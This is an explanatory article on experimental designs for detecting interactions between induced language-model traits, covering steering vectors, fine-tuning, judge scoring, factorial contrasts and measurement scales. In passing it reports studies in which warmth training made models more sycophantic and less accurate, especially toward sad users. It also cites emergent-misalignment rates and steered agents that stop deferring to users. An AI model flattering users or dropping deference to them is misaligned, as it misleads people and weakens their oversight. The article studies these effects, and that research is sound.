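# Factorial and response surface designs for detecting interactions between language model traits

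## What does it mean for two traits of a language model to interact?

A trait of a language model is a tendency in its behavior, such as flattering users (sycophancy) or sounding outgoing (extraversion), that researchers score from the text the model produces. Researchers can induce one trait or several at once. Two traits interact when the effect of inducing one depends on whether the other is present. If they don't interact, their effects add, so researchers can predict the effect of inducing both from measurements of each alone. Testing for an interaction requires an experiment that induces the traits together. A factorial design tests every combination of the traits' settings, which are on and off in the simplest version. A response surface design varies how strongly each trait is induced and fits a function to the results.

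A trait here is a pattern in a model's outputs that researchers can score, and the word implies nothing about an inner personality. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, compiled 53 traits, including empathy in a clinician, patience in a schoolteacher, resourcefulness in an agent that carries out tasks, and general dispositions such as sarcasm and "evil". Their list includes the Big Five of personality psychology (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, or OCEAN), which recur throughout this research. Both models they examined showed all nine of the agent traits by default, so a trait that the experimenter has left "off" may still score high.

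### Inducing a trait

The simplest method is a persona prompt, an instruction such as "be outgoing and talkative" in the system prompt (the text a developer places before the conversation). *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with the two other main methods, steering and fine-tuning. The prompts varied in strength through adverbs like "slightly" and "intensely", and some included examples of the desired style.

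Steering changes a model's activations as it processes text. In each layer, the activation for a token (a word or piece of a word) is a long list of numbers, h. Steering replaces h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space associated with the trait, and α is the steering coefficient, which sets the strength. Researchers compute v from contrasting responses. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, wrote five prompts that elicit a behavior and five that elicit a contrasting behavior or a refusal, then sampled 500 responses from each group. A second language model discarded responses that did not match their prompts. They then averaged the activations over the response tokens of each group and subtracted one average from the other to get v. Features the two groups share, such as topic and grammar, should largely cancel. This procedure requires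 the model to produce examples of the trait. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for "evil" responses, it refused, so they could not compute a vector for that trait this way.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the behavior. Many researchers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of changes to them, called an adapter. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, researchers can multiply it by a number, reverse its sign or add it to another adapter. *Persona cartography charting language model personality* trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of the Big Five personality traits.

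The methods differ in how reliably they produce a trait and how fluent they leave the text. In tests with emotions on Llama 3.1 8B, Banayeeanzade and colleagues got the intended emotion in 87% of open-ended responses using a strongly worded prompt with examples, with fluency of 4.6 on a five-point scale. Adding a vector at every layer reached 92%, but fluency fell to 2.4. Adding a vector at only two middle layers gave about 75% with fluency of 4.3, close to what supervised fine-tuning achieved. It is hard to set a prompt to an exact strength, while a vector's coefficient can be adjusted smoothly but can ruin the text if set too high. Two traits whose effects add when set by prompts may not add when set by vectors.

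### Scoring a trait

Most studies use a judge, a language model that reads a response and rates it for the trait, commonly from 0 to 100. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge and checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits. The two judges' scores rose and fell in similar ways as the steering changed, which supports the trends more than the exact scores.

Other studies report a rate, the share of responses that show the behavior. Hahm and colleagues asked the model ten questions per behavior, sampled an answer to each under ten different seeds (the random starting values for generating text), and had a judge mark each of the 100 answers yes or no. A rate can also be computed by applying thresholds to scores. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) counts a response as misaligned if the judge scores it below 30 for alignment and above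 50 for coherence, a condition that keeps gibberish out of the count. The resulting rate doesn't change if a coherent response's alignment score drops from 60 to 31, but it does if the score drops from 31 to 29.

A third kind of measure uses the model's preference between answers instead of its written answer. The model gets a question with two options, one of which expresses the trait, and before choosing it assigns each option a raw number called a logit. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) subtracts the other option's logit from the trait option's. If we consider only those two answers, the difference equals the log odds of the trait answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other answer's. Log odds rank responses in the same order as probabilities but aren't confined between zero and one. According to the paper, they should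 also track the model's internal activations more linearly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same measure. It suits multiple-choice questions but has no direct counterpart for a page of free text.

### Adding and interacting

Suppose a judge scores a customer-service chatbot for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The chatbot scores 20 with its ordinary prompt, 30 with a prompt asking for warmth, and 35 with a prompt asking for deference. Asking for warmth adds 10 points and asking for deference adds 15, so the additive prediction for both prompts together is 20 + 10 + 15 = 45.

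If the chatbot scores 45 with both prompts, the effects are additive. If it scores 70 instead, the traits interact, and their joint effect is super-additive. Warmth adds 10 points alone but 35 on top of deference. The relation is symmetrical, so deference also gains 25 points, from 15 alone to 40 on top of warmth. A score of 38 would be a sub-additive interaction, in which each trait adds fewer points when combined with the other than it does alone. Detecting an interaction requires all four scores. The usual estimate, the interaction contrast, is the observed joint score minus the additive prediction.

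Whether two traits interact also depends on the outcome measured. Warmth and deference might have purely additive effects on sycophancy scores but interact strongly in their effect on factual accuracy, so a claim that two traits interact is incomplete without the outcome.

Published experiments have found interactions like this, though often between a trait and something else in the conversation. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) fine-tuned five models on warmer rewrites of ordinary chatbot responses. The training raised the error rate on plain factual questions by 7.43 percentage points. The gap in error rate between the warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user's message also expressed sadness, and 5.24 points when it expressed admiration or deference toward the model. In *Linear Personality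 Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), a steering vector moved a model's forced-choice answers from one personality extreme to the other, but it had no observable effect at any coefficient once the prompt described an extraverted character.

### Correlation, spillover and geometric overlap

Two traits correlate when their scores rise and fall together, across responses or across models. Researchers can observe a correlation without inducing either trait, so it can't show what happens when they induce both. Two traits can have additive effects or interact whether or not their scores correlate. Sometimes the scoring itself creates the correlation. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered an agent whose tools included one for asking the user a question. The autonomy score was 1 if the agent never used that tool, and the deference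 score was 1 if it used it at least once, so the deference score was always one minus the autonomy score. The autonomy vector raised autonomy by 0.94 standard deviations and lowered deference by the same amount.

Spillover is the change in one trait's score when the experimenter induces only another. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering a model toward nervousness also made it more careless, and the increase in carelessness was 18% as large as the increase in nervousness. The warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues became more sycophantic, making 11 percentage points more errors than the original models when users stated a false belief. Spillover differs from interaction in that it can be measured with only two conditions, the baseline and a single induced trait, and can occur even when the traits' effects are perfectly additive. The two are easy to confuse because in spillover, too, one trait affects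 another. The chatbot's 10 extra points of sycophancy from the warmth prompt are spillover, and the prediction of 45 already includes them.

An experiment by Hahm and colleagues shows both spillover and interaction. They trained models on documents about invented characters, each with two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages people from keeping human friends. They then fine-tuned the models on only one habit, the rubber-duck style in Ducky's case, and looked for the other. Across three characters and two models, the other habit appeared in 23% to 93% of responses. It appeared in none after training on the documents alone, and fine-tuning alone did not produce it either. The spread from one habit to the other is spillover. Because it appears only after both stages of training, there is also an interaction between the documents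 and the fine-tuning. A rate of zero could hide faint tendencies left by either stage, but the jump is large. Testing whether the two habits themselves interact would require comparing the effect of inducing both together with the sum of their separate effects.

Two traits overlap geometrically if their steering vectors point partly the same way. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, or orthogonal. Orthogonal vectors do not guarantee independent traits, so one cannot determine whether two traits interact by computing angles alone, without generating text.

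*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* tested the idea on three sets of traits in three model families. The vectors for the Big Five and the Myers-Briggs types (MBTI) were nearly orthogonal. Their effective rank, roughly the number of separate directions in a set as a share of the maximum possible, was 97% to 99%. An ad hoc collection of traits had an effective rank of 85%, which indicates substantial overlap. The researchers then removed the overlap with the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector in turn the part that lies along the earlier ones. This made the vectors orthogonal but hardly changed the models' behavior.

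*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found much the same with the Big Five in two models. In Llama 3 8B, reversing the openness vector from negative to positive raised openness by 3.1 points on a five-point scale and lowered neuroticism by 3.5. With fully orthogonal vectors, openness still rose by 2.9 and neuroticism fell by 3.0, and the text was less fluent. Hahm and colleagues also subtracted the overlap from their vectors, but the unwanted habit still appeared in up to 60% to 80% of responses, depending on the character. In Yap's agent, five almost orthogonal vectors, meant for five different traits, all made the model ask the user less and act on its own more. Yap's result calls for some caution because most of the vectors were in different layers, where angles are hard to compare, and all the scores came from counts of tool use.

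Most of these experiments steered one trait at a time, so they show only that the angles between vectors don't predict spillover. There is even stronger reason to doubt that angles predict interaction. If a trait score were a weighted sum of the activations, adding two vectors would add their effects exactly, whatever the angle between them. Overlap would then produce spillover but no interaction. Interaction has to come from what happens after the vectors are added. Later layers transform the activations nonlinearly, each generated word influences the next, and the score has a maximum and a minimum. An angle measures none of these. Two orthogonal vectors that push the same decision in the same direction, such as whether to ask or act, may well be sub-additive, because once one has changed the decision, the other can have little further effect.

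The angles between trait vectors may not be fixed. Researchers usually extract the vectors from a model in its default role as an assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that vectors for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ when a prompt has given the model another persona. Inducing one trait could therefore alter the direction that corresponds to another.

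### What single-trait audits can predict

Researchers have mostly tested traits one at a time. Bhandari and colleagues observe that earlier steering work typically applied one direction and checked only whether the target trait changed. Zeng and colleagues found that researchers had combined vectors only for a handful of selected traits. Computing time is part of the reason, since an exhaustive sweep of a single trait takes around ten hours on a graphics processor. Their 19 general traits make 171 pairs and, counting every on-off combination, 524,288 configurations. If effects add throughout, a baseline run and 19 single-trait runs are enough to predict all of them. Otherwise, these runs cannot show which combinations will depart from the prediction, or by how much.

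Deployed models have combinations of traits. For example, one company fine-tunes a model to be friendly, another writes a system prompt that makes it deferential, and then a user in distress talks to it. The warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests at rates similar to the originals. An auditor who used only those tests would have passed most of the warm models. An auditor who added plain factual questions would have found the loss of accuracy but underestimated it for sad users.

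## How does a factorial experiment estimate an interaction?

A century ago, crop researchers designed experiments to overcome the limits of single-factor tests, and these designs apply directly to language models. Yates (1937), in *The design and analysis of factorial experiments*, called the sets of treatments that these experiments combine "factors". In an experiment on traits, a factor might be a persona prompt or a steering coefficient. Its settings are its levels, and each combination of levels across factors is a cell, so two traits that can each be on or off make four cells.

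### The case for varying factors together

The practice goes back to at least 1852, when researchers at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England, laid out a barley field in crossing strips so that every combination of several fertilizers appeared on some plot. Later experimenters, worried by uneven soil, tended to make a few simple comparisons and repeat them. Fisher (1926) thought this was a mistake. In *The arrangement of field experiments*, he rejected the maxim that one should ask nature one question at a time and recommended "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", because the answer to one question often depends on another.

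Yates (1935), in *Complex Experiments*, used an imaginary quarrel over a new crop to argue for testing every variety with every level of fertilizer. One experimenter tests fertilizers on a single variety, while another compares varieties at a single level of fertilizer. After three years, the second experimenter recommends a different variety. The fertilizer results now apply to a variety that nobody will grow, and the variety results apply to a level of fertilizer that nobody recommends. Testing every combination avoids this problem and shows whether the varieties respond differently to fertilizer. If they respond alike, it also saves effort, because each plot counts towards both comparisons.

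Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for some behavior at baseline, 30 with trait A and 25 with trait B. If the effects add, it will score 45 with both traits. But the three scores are just as consistent with a score of 30 or 60 with both traits. Measuring them more precisely doesn't help, because none of them comes from a model with both traits.

### Estimating the interaction from four scores

Suppose the researchers now run the missing cell and the model scores 60.

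| | B off | B on | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A off | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| A on | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Effect of A | +20 | +35 | |

The interaction contrast is therefore 60 − 30 − 25 + 10 = 15. It also equals the difference between a factor's two simple effects, which are the effects of that factor at each level of the other. Trait A adds 20 points without B and 35 with B, so the difference is again 15.

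The main effect of a factor is the average of its simple effects, which is 27.5 points for A and 22.5 points for B. When traits interact, a factor's main effect may not match its effect in any condition the researchers tested, and here A never adds 27.5 points.

Yates worked through the same arithmetic with peas grown with nitrogen, potash, both or neither. Nitrogen alone raised the total yield from 317.3 to 365.1, and potash alone lowered it to 307.5. The additive prediction for both was therefore 355.3, but the plots with both yielded 327.1, which is 28.2 less. Yates reported half of this difference, −14.1, as the interaction. Halving gives the interaction the same standard error (a measure of uncertainty) as the main effects. It also makes the simple effects easy to recover. For example, subtracting −14.1 from nitrogen's main effect of 33.7 gives 47.8, its effect without potash. Textbooks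 still draw on Yates's definitions, so a published "interaction" may be half the contrast used here.

A main effect near zero can hide simple effects of opposite sign. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) tested an agent with two feedback channels, fact return and skill return. Out of 600 attempts in each condition, the agent succeeded 358 times with neither channel, 343 with skill return only, 362 with fact return only and 379 with both. Turning on skill return reduced successes by 15 when fact return was off and increased them by 17 when it was on. The main effect of skill return, the average of these two changes, was one additional success. The interaction contrast, the difference between them, was 32 successes, or 5.33 percentage points.

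Statisticians have long argued about how much this matters. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces the dispute to the discussion of Yates's 1935 paper. Jerzy Neyman objected that experimenters want to know simple effects, which factorial experiments estimate poorly. He added that an interaction could be large enough to make the main effects misleading and still go undetected. Yates replied that only a factorial experiment can assess interactions at all. Neyman's objection is serious for experiments with few prompts or training runs, but the remedy is to collect more data, because dropping the joint cell would leave the interaction unknown.

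Walwyn and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trial of text messages for people trying to quit smoking. One kind of message aimed to improve their capability to quit, and the other aimed to improve their opportunity. After a month, 41% of those who received neither kind reported that they had stopped, compared with 43% of those who received either kind alone and 31% of those who received both. The interaction was statistically significant, but neither main effect was, meaning that chance could plausibly explain main effects of that size. An analyst who looked for interactions only among factors with significant main effects would have concluded that the messages made no difference.

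### Coding the factors in a regression

Researchers usually estimate all the effects together with a regression, and the coefficients depend on how they code the levels. Let a and b stand for the settings of traits A and B. If off is 0 and on is 1, this equation reproduces the four scores in the table:

score = 10 + 20a + 15b + 15ab

The 10 is the baseline, 20 and 15 are the simple effects of each trait without the other, and the coefficient of ab is the interaction contrast. If off is −1 and on is +1, the same scores give a different equation:

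score = 31.25 + 13.75a + 11.25b + 3.75ab

The constant is now the mean of the four cells. The coefficients of a and b are half the main effects, because turning a trait on moves its variable by two units, from −1 to +1. The interaction contrast of 15 involves a two-unit change in both variables, so the coefficient of the product ab is a quarter of 15, or 3.75.

Both equations predict the same four scores, and testing whether the coefficient of ab is zero gives the same result under either coding. However, dropping the ab term under 0/1 coding changes the coefficient of a from 20 to 27.5, because the coefficient then estimates the main effect. Under −1/+1 coding, the coefficient of a stays at 13.75 if all cells have the same number of observations.

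Recent work uses both codings. *Lifelong Context Adaptation* uses 0/1, while *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models trained with five design features switched on or off, uses −1/+1. Readers comparing two-way interaction coefficients between the two codings have to multiply the −1/+1 coefficients by four.

### Three traits

Three traits make eight cells. Write y₁₁₀ for the score with A and B on and C off, and label the other cells in the same way. The three-way interaction contrast is:

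y₁₁₁ − y₁₁₀ − y₁₀₁ − y₀₁₁ + y₁₀₀ + y₀₁₀ + y₀₀₁ − y₀₀₀

The three-way interaction contrast is the interaction contrast of A and B with C on, minus the same contrast with C off. It is zero if C does not change the interaction between A and B.

Each pair of traits also has a two-way interaction. The coefficient for A and B gives the interaction between them when C is off under 0/1 coding, but reflects the average of their interactions with C off and with C on under −1/+1 coding. The two coefficients can have opposite signs if the three-way interaction is large, so with three or more traits the choice of coding can change the result of a test for a two-way interaction.

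A two-way interaction can easily be mistaken for a three-way one. Suppose trait C adds 5 points to every cell in the earlier example, so the scores with C on are 15, 35, 30 and 65. C doesn't interact with A or B, and the three-way contrast is 65 − 60 − 35 − 30 + 30 + 25 + 15 − 10 = 0. But the score with all three traits, minus the baseline and each trait's effect in isolation, is 65 − 10 − 20 − 15 − 5 = 15, which is the interaction between A and B. In general, this subtraction gives the sum of the three two-way interactions (each with the third trait off) and the three-way interaction.

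Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, calculated this sum and called it the three-way interaction. They varied three parts of a prompt and measured how often the model wrote correct code:

- The output format was free-form, JSON or XML.
- The persona was absent, a generic developer or an expert Python developer.
- The urgency was absent, moderate (a request for thorough, accurate work) or extreme (a production outage with jobs at stake).

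Five OpenAI models each answered 164 programming problems once under each of the resulting 27 prompts, giving 22,140 evaluations. Eight of the prompts had all three constraints. Averaged over those eight, the joint score was 7.6 percentage points below the additive prediction for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 points below it for GPT-4o. It was 1.7 points above the prediction for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.3 points above it for GPT-4.1. The researchers excluded the fifth model, o3-mini, from this calculation because single constraints had such large effects that combinations reached the ceiling.

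We can break down the −7.6 for GPT-4o-mini using the published averages. If we pool the two active levels of each factor, format and urgency have an interaction of about −10 points. The other two pairs have interactions of about +1 each, and the three-way interaction is close to zero. An experiment on format and urgency alone would therefore have found nearly all of the interaction. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives a three-way interaction of about +1, opposite in sign to the reported −4.2.

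Jadhav and colleagues call these results "super-additive degradation", which makes them sound worse than they are. The largest shortfall was for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency. The additive prediction was 85.4% and the model scored 73.2%, a gap of 12.2 points. But that was only one solved problem fewer than its baseline score of 73.8%. JSON and moderate urgency had each improved the score when used alone, and the combination lost those gains. Under the definitions used here, the joint effect was sub-additive. The average score with all three constraints was 78.4%, still above the baseline.

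The study also shows that a simple effect and a main effect can have opposite signs. JSON alone raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 5.5 points, but averaged over all personas and levels of urgency, it lowered the score by 2.7 points. Jadhav and colleagues call both quantities "main effects".

### Factors with more than two levels

Describing the interaction between two factors with three levels each takes more than one contrast, because JSON might interact with moderate urgency while XML does not. Factors with p and q levels have (p − 1)(q − 1) independent interaction contrasts, so format and urgency have four. This number is called the interaction's degrees of freedom. With 0/1 coding, each contrast compares one active level of each factor with the baseline. The contrast for JSON and moderate urgency, for example, is the score with both, minus the scores with JSON alone and with moderate urgency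 alone, plus the score with neither.

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests all these contrasts together. Researchers use the average for each level and the overall mean to calculate the score each cell would have if the effects were additive. They square the gap between each cell's mean and this score, add up the squares over all observations and divide by the degrees of freedom. Dividing the result by the variance within cells gives the F statistic. If there is no interaction, F should be around 1, and a value far above 1 is evidence of an interaction.

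*No Universal Courtesy* (2026) used this test on five categories of politeness in prompts and three kinds of conversation history. Five models each supplied one quality score per cell, for a total of 75 scores per language. The English scores showed no sign that the effect of politeness depended on the history (F = 0.323, with eight degrees of freedom for the interaction, p = 0.954). This is weak evidence that the effects are additive, because the analysis treated the models as interchangeable repetitions. Doing so adds the differences between models to the variance within cells, and an interaction that ran in opposite directions in different models would average out.

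An F test gives no direct measure of how large an interaction is. One common measure is omega squared (ω²), an estimate of the share of the total variation in scores that an effect explains:

ω² = (SS_effect − df_effect × MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

SS is a sum of squares, df is the degrees of freedom and MS_error is the variance within cells. Researchers set negative values of ω² to zero. The subtraction corrects for chance, which alone gives every effect a positive sum of squares. Eta squared, a simpler measure, divides the effect's sum of squares by the total without this correction. For the politeness interaction, eta squared was 0.034, but the same figures give an ω² of zero. For the significant main effect of conversation history, eta squared was 0.111 and ω² works out at 0.084.

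*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) used ω² to rank four settings and their two-way interactions on five benchmarks. With this many comparisons, some values will be large by chance, and the same slides appeared in several conditions, which violates the test's assumption of independence. The researchers used this analysis to generate hypotheses to check at full scale and then on new models and data.

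An interaction can be large in practice even when its ω² is small. In the four-cell example, the interaction accounts for only 4% of the variation between cell means but contributes 15 of the 50 points that the two traits jointly add. The contrast in points is more useful for predicting a joint score.

### Two common errors

The first is to leave out the baseline. Without it, researchers may compare the joint score with the sum of the single-trait scores, which counts the baseline twice. Suppose a model scores 40 with neither trait, 50 with either one and 60 with both. The effects are additive, but the joint score is 40 points below the sum of the single-trait scores. The error grows with the baseline, which can be high because models show many traits by default. Some reduced designs leave out the cell with every trait off. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* ran 16 of its 32 possible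 combinations in its core experiment, without that cell, and could still estimate two-way interactions by assuming that higher-order ones were small. With only two traits, the three remaining cells are not enough to estimate the interaction.

The other error is to infer an interaction because an effect is significant in one condition but not in another, instead of testing the interaction contrast itself. Suppose trait A adds 10 points without B and 6 points with B, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is significant at the usual threshold and the second is not. But the two effects differ by only 4 points, with a standard error of about 5.7 if the estimates are independent, so there is little evidence of an interaction. Conversely, A's effects of 20 and 35 points in the earlier example could both be highly significant even though the traits interact.

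Jadhav and colleagues instead tested differences between pairs of cells. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with extreme urgency alone (82.9%) than with JSON, the expert persona and moderate urgency together (73.2%). This difference mixes simple effects with interactions, and the researchers had chosen the best of the one-constraint prompts and the worst of the three-constraint prompts. They found no significant differences between pairs for GPT-4.1-mini, which they considered consistent with its near-zero interaction. These results don't establish that the constraints interact differently in the two models. That would require estimating the interaction contrast and its uncertainty in each model, then testing the difference between the two contrasts.

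### Patterns in the joint outcome

An interaction contrast doesn't show which combination works best. A contrast of −10 could mean that the second of two helpful interventions adds nothing, or that it does harm. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies joint outcomes into four patterns. The study tested agents with and without a skill (a set of reusable written instructions) and with two versions of the harness (the software around the model). The richer harness reported errors to the model and let it retry. The examples below give scores out of 100 with neither addition, the skill only, the richer harness only, and both.

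| Pattern | Joint outcome | Example scores | Contrast | Requires a non-zero contrast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Both help alone, but together they do about as well as the better one | 36.6, 77.0, 78.6, 77.6 | −41.4 | Yes, negative |
| Activation | Neither helps noticeably alone, but together they do | 25.9, 24.0, 26.8, 34.9 | +10.0 | No |
| Complementarity | Together they beat the better one, with a positive contrast | 4.2, 1.7, 58.9, 85.7 | +29.3 | Yes, positive |
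| Interference | Together they do worse than one that helps alone | 33.9, 1.7, 88.6, 1.7 | −54.7 | No |

Jin and colleagues counted a change as noticeable if it exceeded five points. Two additions that gain 4 points each and 8 together therefore count as activation, although their effects are additive. If one addition gains 20 points, another loses 10 and the pair gains 10, the result counts as interference, although the contrast is again zero. Absorption requires a negative contrast if each addition gains more than five points alone. The sizes of the table's contrasts for complementarity and interference are uncertain because both examples include scores near the bottom of the scale.

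About 14% of the 21,948 combinations of task, model and skill fit one of the four patterns, most commonly interference (6.5%). These figures don't show how often the interventions interact, since some cases of activation and interference may be additive and some unclassified cases may not be. Chance probably also has a large effect on the classifications, because each score was an average of three runs. On a pass-or-fail task, one different result moves the score by 33 points, far more than the five-point threshold.

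Jin and colleagues have better evidence of interaction from whole benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks, they took the average score for each of the 64 combinations of four models, four skill conditions and four harnesses, then predicted it from the other 63. With main effects alone, the predictions explained an average of 73% of the variation. Including two-way interactions raised this to 81% and improved the predictions on seven of the eight benchmarks. Some of this improvement may come from skills or harnesses that suit particular models, rather than from interactions between skills and harnesses.

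## Can a change of measurement scale create or remove an interaction?

An interaction contrast adds and subtracts scores, so a rise from 5% to 15% counts as much as a rise from 45% to 55%. Converting the scores to log odds keeps their order but changes the spacing between them, so the contrast may shrink to zero or change sign.

### One result on four scales

Suppose a model shows an unwanted behavior in 5% of its responses at baseline and in 20% with either of two traits alone. Each trait adds 15 percentage points, so the additive prediction for both together is 35%.

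We can also measure the effects in log odds. The odds of the behavior are 5 to 95 (0.053) at baseline and 20 to 80 (0.25) with either trait alone, so each trait multiplies the odds by 4.75. Adding log odds is the same as multiplying odds, so the predicted odds with both traits are 0.25 × 4.75 = 1.19, a probability of about 54%.

If the researchers then observe 54%, they have a 19-point interaction in probability and no interaction in log odds. Other scales give other answers:

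| Scale on which effects add | Effect of each trait | Prediction for both | An observed 54% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Adds 15 points | 35% | Super-additive |
| Log odds | Multiplies the odds by 4.75 | 54% | Additive |
| Log of the probability | Multiplies the rate by 4 | 80% | Sub-additive |
| Log of the probability of avoiding the behavior | Multiplies the chance of avoiding it by 0.84 | 33% | Super-additive |

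Each of these scales is reasonable. The last one, for example, suits a model in which each trait has a separate chance of triggering the behavior. *The Problem with Interactions* (Grossmann, 2025) gives a similar example with rates of 60% at baseline, 80% with one factor and 30% with the other. If there is no interaction, the rate with both factors is 50% on the probability scale, 53.3% on the log-odds scale and 40% on the log-probability scale.

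The choice of scale matters less when all the rates are near 50%, where probability and log odds agree closely, as Rohrer and Arslan (2021) point out in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*. If the behavior occurs in 40% of responses at baseline and 50% with either trait, adding the two effects gives 60% for the pair on both scales.

### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, described the problem for research on memory. Psychologists measure how often people recall an item to learn about something they can't observe, such as the quality of the stored information. Better information should improve recall, but the exact shape of the curve relating the two is usually unknown.

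Loftus imagined an experiment in which recall fell between 5 and 20 seconds in two conditions, and fell further in one of them. The larger drop does not establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the conclusion depends on how recall relates to the quality of the information. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship, all of which rise throughout. With two of them, the quality of the information declined faster in the condition with the larger drop in recall. With the third it declined equally in both conditions, and with the fourth it declined more slowly in the condition with the larger drop.

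A judge's sycophancy score has the same relation to a model's underlying tendency to flatter. If researchers know only that a stronger tendency produces a higher score, they can still conclude that a trait raises the tendency, because that requires only the order of the scores. But they can't conclude from most interactions in the scores that the traits interact in their effect on the tendency, or from additive scores that their effects on it are additive.

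Psychologists had already met this problem in studies where people rated the personalities of others. Birnbaum (1974), in *Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, noted that researchers usually treat a good fit to an additive model as support for both the model and the rating scale. A poor fit could therefore mean that either one is wrong.

Even a perfectly accurate judge can find an interaction in behavior that is absent from the process underlying it. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, give a made-up example about amateur runners who register for a 5 km race either three months or one week ahead, with or without a friend. Having a friend adds one training run a week in both groups. Because extra training has diminishing returns, this cuts the race time from 30 to 25 minutes for late registrants but only from 23 to 22 minutes for early ones.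 The interaction in the accurately measured race times is real, but there is none in training. Similarly, two traits might combine additively in a model's activations and still interact in its behavior.

### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions survive every rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. In a crossover interaction, for example, trait A raises the score when trait B is off and lowers it when B is on. An order-preserving rescaling can't turn a rise into a fall, so A's two simple effects keep opposite signs and can never become equal. If the direction of each trait's effect doesn't depend on whether the other trait is on or off, some order-preserving rescaling makes the effects additive, so the interaction is removable.

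Garcia-Marques and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the effects determine whether a change of scale can remove an interaction. In a two-by-two experiment, the interaction is removable if half its contrast (Yates's form) is smaller than both main effects. In the earlier example with scores of 10, 30, 25 and 60, half the contrast is 7.5 and the main effects are 27.5 and 22.5, so the interaction is removable. Taking logarithms overcorrects and reverses the interaction, because the predicted score for both traits together becomes 30 × 25 / 10 = 75, more than the observed 60.

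In *Lifelong Context Adaptation*, skill return hurt the agent with two feedback channels when fact return was absent and helped it when fact return was present. No rescaling would remove this reversal, because half the interaction contrast is 16 successes and skill return's main effect is only one. But the reversal may be due to chance, since each change is under three percentage points, about one standard error if the 600 attempts in each condition were independent.

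Crossover interactions seem to be rare. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions in a year's issues of a journal on the psychology of aging and found that only four were crossovers. They also showed made-up results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, and asked whether they agreed with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. Only four of the 100 identified the removable interaction.

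### Ceilings and floors

Judge scores usually range from 0 to 100. If a model scores 60 at baseline and 85 with either trait alone, the additive prediction for both traits is 110. The joint score can't exceed 100, so the interaction contrast can't be higher than −10, however the traits affect the underlying tendency.

A ceiling can limit how much a trait raises scores even when the mean is well below it. If half the prompts score the maximum of 100 and half score 40, the mean is 70, but a second trait can raise scores on only half of the prompts. Researchers should look at the distribution of scores in each cell as well as the mean.

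When two traits both raise the score, a ceiling makes additive effects look sub-additive, because equal increases in the tendency produce smaller and smaller increases in the score. A floor makes them look super-additive. Loftus's analysis also shows that if the curve relating the score to the tendency only flattens as the tendency grows, the curve alone can't produce a super-additive score. Super-additive results near a ceiling are therefore better evidence of interaction than sub-additive ones.

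Rohrer and Arslan recommend statistical models that account for the limits of the rating scale. A censored regression treats a score of 100 as "100 or more", and an ordinal regression uses the order of the ratings without assuming they are evenly spaced. In their simulated data, a ceiling produced a spurious interaction that disappeared under censored regression. Both methods need assumptions about the hidden scale, so it is better to choose prompts and trait strengths that keep scores away from the limits.

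### When only the joint cell rises

Sometimes a behavior never appears at baseline or with either trait alone, but does appear with both. Any strictly order-preserving rescaling keeps the three zero scores equal and the score with both traits above them, so in theory it can't remove the interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues nevertheless call this pattern "borderline nonremovable", because it depends on conditions being exactly equal, and failing to detect a difference doesn't establish that they are.

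A floor can produce this pattern from additive effects. The misalignment rate described earlier counts coherent responses that score below 30 for alignment. Suppose every response is coherent and scores 80 at baseline, and each trait lowers the score by 30. The alignment scores in the four cells are then 80, 50, 50 and 20, so the effects are additive. The misalignment rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The threshold treats 80 and 50 the same, so it doesn't strictly preserve order, and the theoretical guarantee no longer applies. Garcia-Marques and colleagues warn of the same problem with any measure that misses small differences.

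Small samples can hide effects too. Suppose the true rate is one in a million at baseline and one in a thousand with either trait alone. Each trait multiplies the odds by about 1,000, so if the effects add in log odds, the rate with both traits is about 50%. An experimenter who sampled 100 responses per cell would probably see none in the baseline and single-trait cells and about 50 in the cell with both traits.

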